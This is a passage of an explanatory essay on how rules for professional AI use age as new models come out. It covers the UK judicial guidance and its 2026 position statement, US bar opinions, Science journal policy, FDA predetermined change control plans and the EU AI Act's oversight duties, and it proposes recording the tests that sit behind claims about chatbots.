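The sorting involves judgement, since "Read the underlying documents" could count as a duty as well as a check. In these counts, claims about AI's weaknesses changed only as often as duties did, and always by addition or slight rewording. The judiciary added that wrong answers "are not infrequent" and that the sources a chatbot cites may also be invented, and it withdrew no earlier warning about what AI does badly. It did drop practical security advice and the section on Copilot Chat.

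The sentence that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" stayed the same through both revisions. In December 2023 "current" meant chatbots of the GPT-4 generation, and by October 2025 it included GPT-5. No version gives evidence for the claim. In the Princeton study of court citations, GPT-5 caught most of the misused cases but also raised many false alarms. Catching misused cases takes some legal reasoning, so the sentence was at least too sweeping by October 2025.

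The list of signs that a litigant has used AI has become dated in a similar way. Since 2023 it has included American spelling and unfamiliar cases, sometimes from the US. Litigants can avoid the first sign by asking the chatbot for British spelling. The sign added in October 2025, a leftover phrase such as "as an AI language model", identifies only people who pasted a chatbot's text without reading it.

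All three versions of the judicial guidance state that public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) reports in a postscript that an AI expert questioned this. It also gives Claude's answer, which was that the major chatbots do not train on conversations by default and do not remember earlier ones when a user starts afresh. The blogger could see no way to check this except by asking another chatbot.

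Claude was partly wrong too. By then OpenAI trained on ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, and ChatGPT could draw on a user's own earlier chats. Reading the companies' published terms would have answered most of the question without a second chatbot. Claude did agree that judges were sensible to treat anything they type as published to the world. Judges who do this are safe whichever account of the technology is right.

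### The 2026 position statement

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary did not revise its October 2025 guidance in the following year. On 9 October 2026 it issued a separate document, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out how the courts choose and govern AI tools and refers to that guidance as the latest.

Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use. They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* adds that AI may not decide cases or replace a judge's assessment of the evidence. A steering group will examine each new product or use before it goes ahead.

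Disabling web access protects confidential material and blocks hidden instructions on web pages. But unless the courts connect the tool to a law database, it then has to cite cases from memory, which is when models are most likely to invent things.

The requirement to verify every output is also hard to follow. In their pilots, the courts measured how much human checking transcription, summaries and chronologies each needed. The statement still sets one standard for all three, so it doesn't help a judge decide whether a chronology needs ten minutes of checking or an hour.

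### Lawyers in the United States

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, based its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 on duties lawyers already had, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts. Its ethics committee called AI tools a "rapidly moving target" and made few claims about what they could not do. The committee wrote that how much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task.

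The committee gave the example of a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts. She need not read every contract if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared the summaries with the contracts herself, and found them accurate. This is a known-answer test, but its result applies only to the model she tested, and the vendor might replace that model a month later. The committee reminded lawyers to stay alert to the risks as the tools change, but it did not tell them when to repeat the test.

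Opinion 512 was still the ABA's guidance in September 2026, when *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* (Walter, 2026) reviewed it alongside four state opinions from 2024 and 2025. Walter, a lawyer who advises small companies, considers the advice generally sound but objects that it assumes a firm with a committee, a security team and a general counsel. A lawyer working alone has to examine vendors' terms, keep training records and write an AI policy herself, and she may have to review some of this again when a new model comes out.

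State bars have responded to agents by writing new rules. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, covered generative AI. The Bar's proposed opinion on agents became public in December 2026, almost three years later. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before a trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's judgment. Lawyers should also tell clients when the clients are communicating with an AI program, and warn them that their own chats with outside AI services may not be legally privileged.

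The Florida Bar's stated reason for banning depositions by AI agents is that the work calls for the lawyer's own judgment, not that agents question witnesses badly. A more skilful agent would therefore not make the ban obsolete. The Bar could still change the rule, but that would be a decision about who should do a lawyer's work.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, contains 20 operative guidelines arranged mainly by professional duty, including one on agentic AI and systems authorised to act. The guidelines take up about 11 of the 96 pages, and the practical commentary is separate. The association's committee recommended periodic updates.

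Other lawyers want the rules to be more permanent. A New York City Bar committee called for a national AI framework within the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The Model Rules are a template that states adopt one by one, often with changes, so AI rules written into them would carry more authority and take longer to correct.

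### From a ban to disclosure in science publishing

The *Science* family of journals reversed its rule within ten months. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and that doing so would be scientific misconduct. In November 2023 the journals began allowing AI help with writing if authors disclosed it and gave the full prompt and the version of the tool.

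Under the policy, an AI tool still could not be an author, and human authors were still responsible for the paper's accuracy. The part that changed was a prohibition. This does not fit the guess that claims about AI go out of date first, and it differs from the judges' guidance, where prohibitions lasted. Asking authors to disclose the model version also lets later readers tell which model produced the text.

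Writers' organisations have also had to accept that people use these tools. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors*, last changed in May 2026, opens by saying that generative AI is ubiquitous and that some writers already use it in their work.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical regulators can require a company to work out in advance how a product will change. In the United States a maker normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI software that improves through retraining would need this again and again. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final guidance on AI software, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

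- a description of the changes the maker expects to make;
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how the maker will release it and inform users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without asking again. In one FDA example, software monitors patients for signs that they are becoming unstable. If the plan covers retraining the software to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies, the maker may release the retrained version. If that version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker needs a new authorisation to sell it for that purpose, because the plan did not include this.

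The FDA recommends that makers tell users the software can change, and that makers update the labelling when it does. For a nurse, the updated label is a simple form of the differences training that pilots get, because the maker should state in it what is different, although she may not read it.

A plan also protects users' habits only if its tests check whether errors have moved to different cases. Retrained software can pass a test of average performance and still miss emergencies that the old version caught, as in the example of the doctor whose updated system began making mistakes about elderly patients. A plan can guard against this by setting a minimum test result for each patient group.

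The FDA's method of judging planned changes would be hard to copy for general chatbots. The FDA can judge a planned change because the device has a stated medical purpose, which limits what the maker has to test. People ask a chatbot about subjects as different as contracts, recipes and chest pains, so its maker would have more to test.

### The EU's duties on instructions and oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places related duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, in credit decisions, or by courts to research and interpret facts and law. Makers must supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and known limits, the situations in which it may cause harm, and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. The instructions must also describe any changes the maker planned when it first assessed the system. An unplanned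 change that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act requires a new assessment.

Makers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override or ignore its output, and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

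These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

When the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will require that users get an official document that is updated when the system changes. No chatbot vendor now has to provide one. But most everyday uses of a chatbot are not high-risk under the Act, so an accountant who uses one to draft letters will get no such document. Overseers' awareness that they may rely too much on the system is also a weak safeguard, because people in experiments often missed errors they had been asked to look for.

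### Revisions and model releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with Fable 5.1 in between, an average of two and a half months between releases. No professional body covered here revised its rules nearly as fast.

| Rules or model | Dates | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, England and Wales | December 2023, April 2025, October 2025 | 16 months, then 6, then at least 12 without a revision |
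| ABA Opinion 512 | July 2024 | At least 26 months without a revision |
| Florida Bar | January 2024, proposal in December 2026 | About 35 months |
| *Science* journals | January 2023, November 2023 | 10 months |
| Claude Fable | June to November 2026 | About 2.5 months |

These delays are much shorter than the 15 years that radar took, or the 13 for passwords. Even so, a company releasing models at Anthropic's pace will put out four or five in a year when the rules stay unchanged. Approval alone can take as long as the gap between releases. Robert reports that a committee was due to vote on Florida's proposal in the second week of December, with the final vote probably in the spring.

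Not every model release makes a rule wrong, and faster revision would not have fixed everything. The judiciary revised its guidance twice in 2025 and kept the outdated sentence on legal analysis both times. The April revision also kept an outdated reference to Google Bard.

### Lasting principles or dated advice

One response to the gap is to write only principles that no model release can make obsolete. The 1972 collision rules did this by forbidding assumptions based on scanty radar information. The judges' rule to check accuracy before relying on an answer has also needed no change since 2023, but it does not define what counts as checking. The Delaware lawyers who deleted the quotation marks around their invented quotations but kept the false descriptions could have believed they had checked.

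The other response is to tie each piece of advice to a named model and a date, as Anthropic does in its prompting guides. Readers then know exactly what to do and can see when the advice might be out of date, but they have to check back for newer versions. A copy of the judges' December 2023 guidance is still on the Council of Europe's document site, and nothing in it shows that the judiciary has replaced it twice.

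Detailed advice also becomes unreliable quickly. Suppose each new release has a 10% chance of making a particular claim about chatbots wrong. After five releases, that claim has a 59% chance of still being right. If a document contains six such claims and they fail independently, there is a 4% chance that all six are still right. A principle with a 1% chance of failing at each release would have a 95% chance of surviving the same five.

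In *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the Australian state of Victoria on changing its laws, describes guidelines as a flexible way to ensure safe use of AI. They are flexible only if somebody has the job of changing them. The English courts now have a steering group that could do this, and New York's commentary is separate from its operative guidelines, so it could be updated without changing them.

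Lasting advice can still be specific. "Read the underlying documents" is as specific as any advice about Google Bard, and it applies whichever model wrote the summary. But a summary saves little time for a judge who reads every document in full, except by showing where to look first. Anyone who wants to relax the rule for routine papers needs evidence about a particular tool, and that evidence will become dated.

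The judiciary could make such claims easier to revise by recording the test behind each one. The sentence about unconvincing legal analysis could instead list which chatbots judges tested on problems from decided cases, in what month, and how many of the answers they judged sound. Whoever next revises the guidance could then give the same problems to the newest models and update the number.
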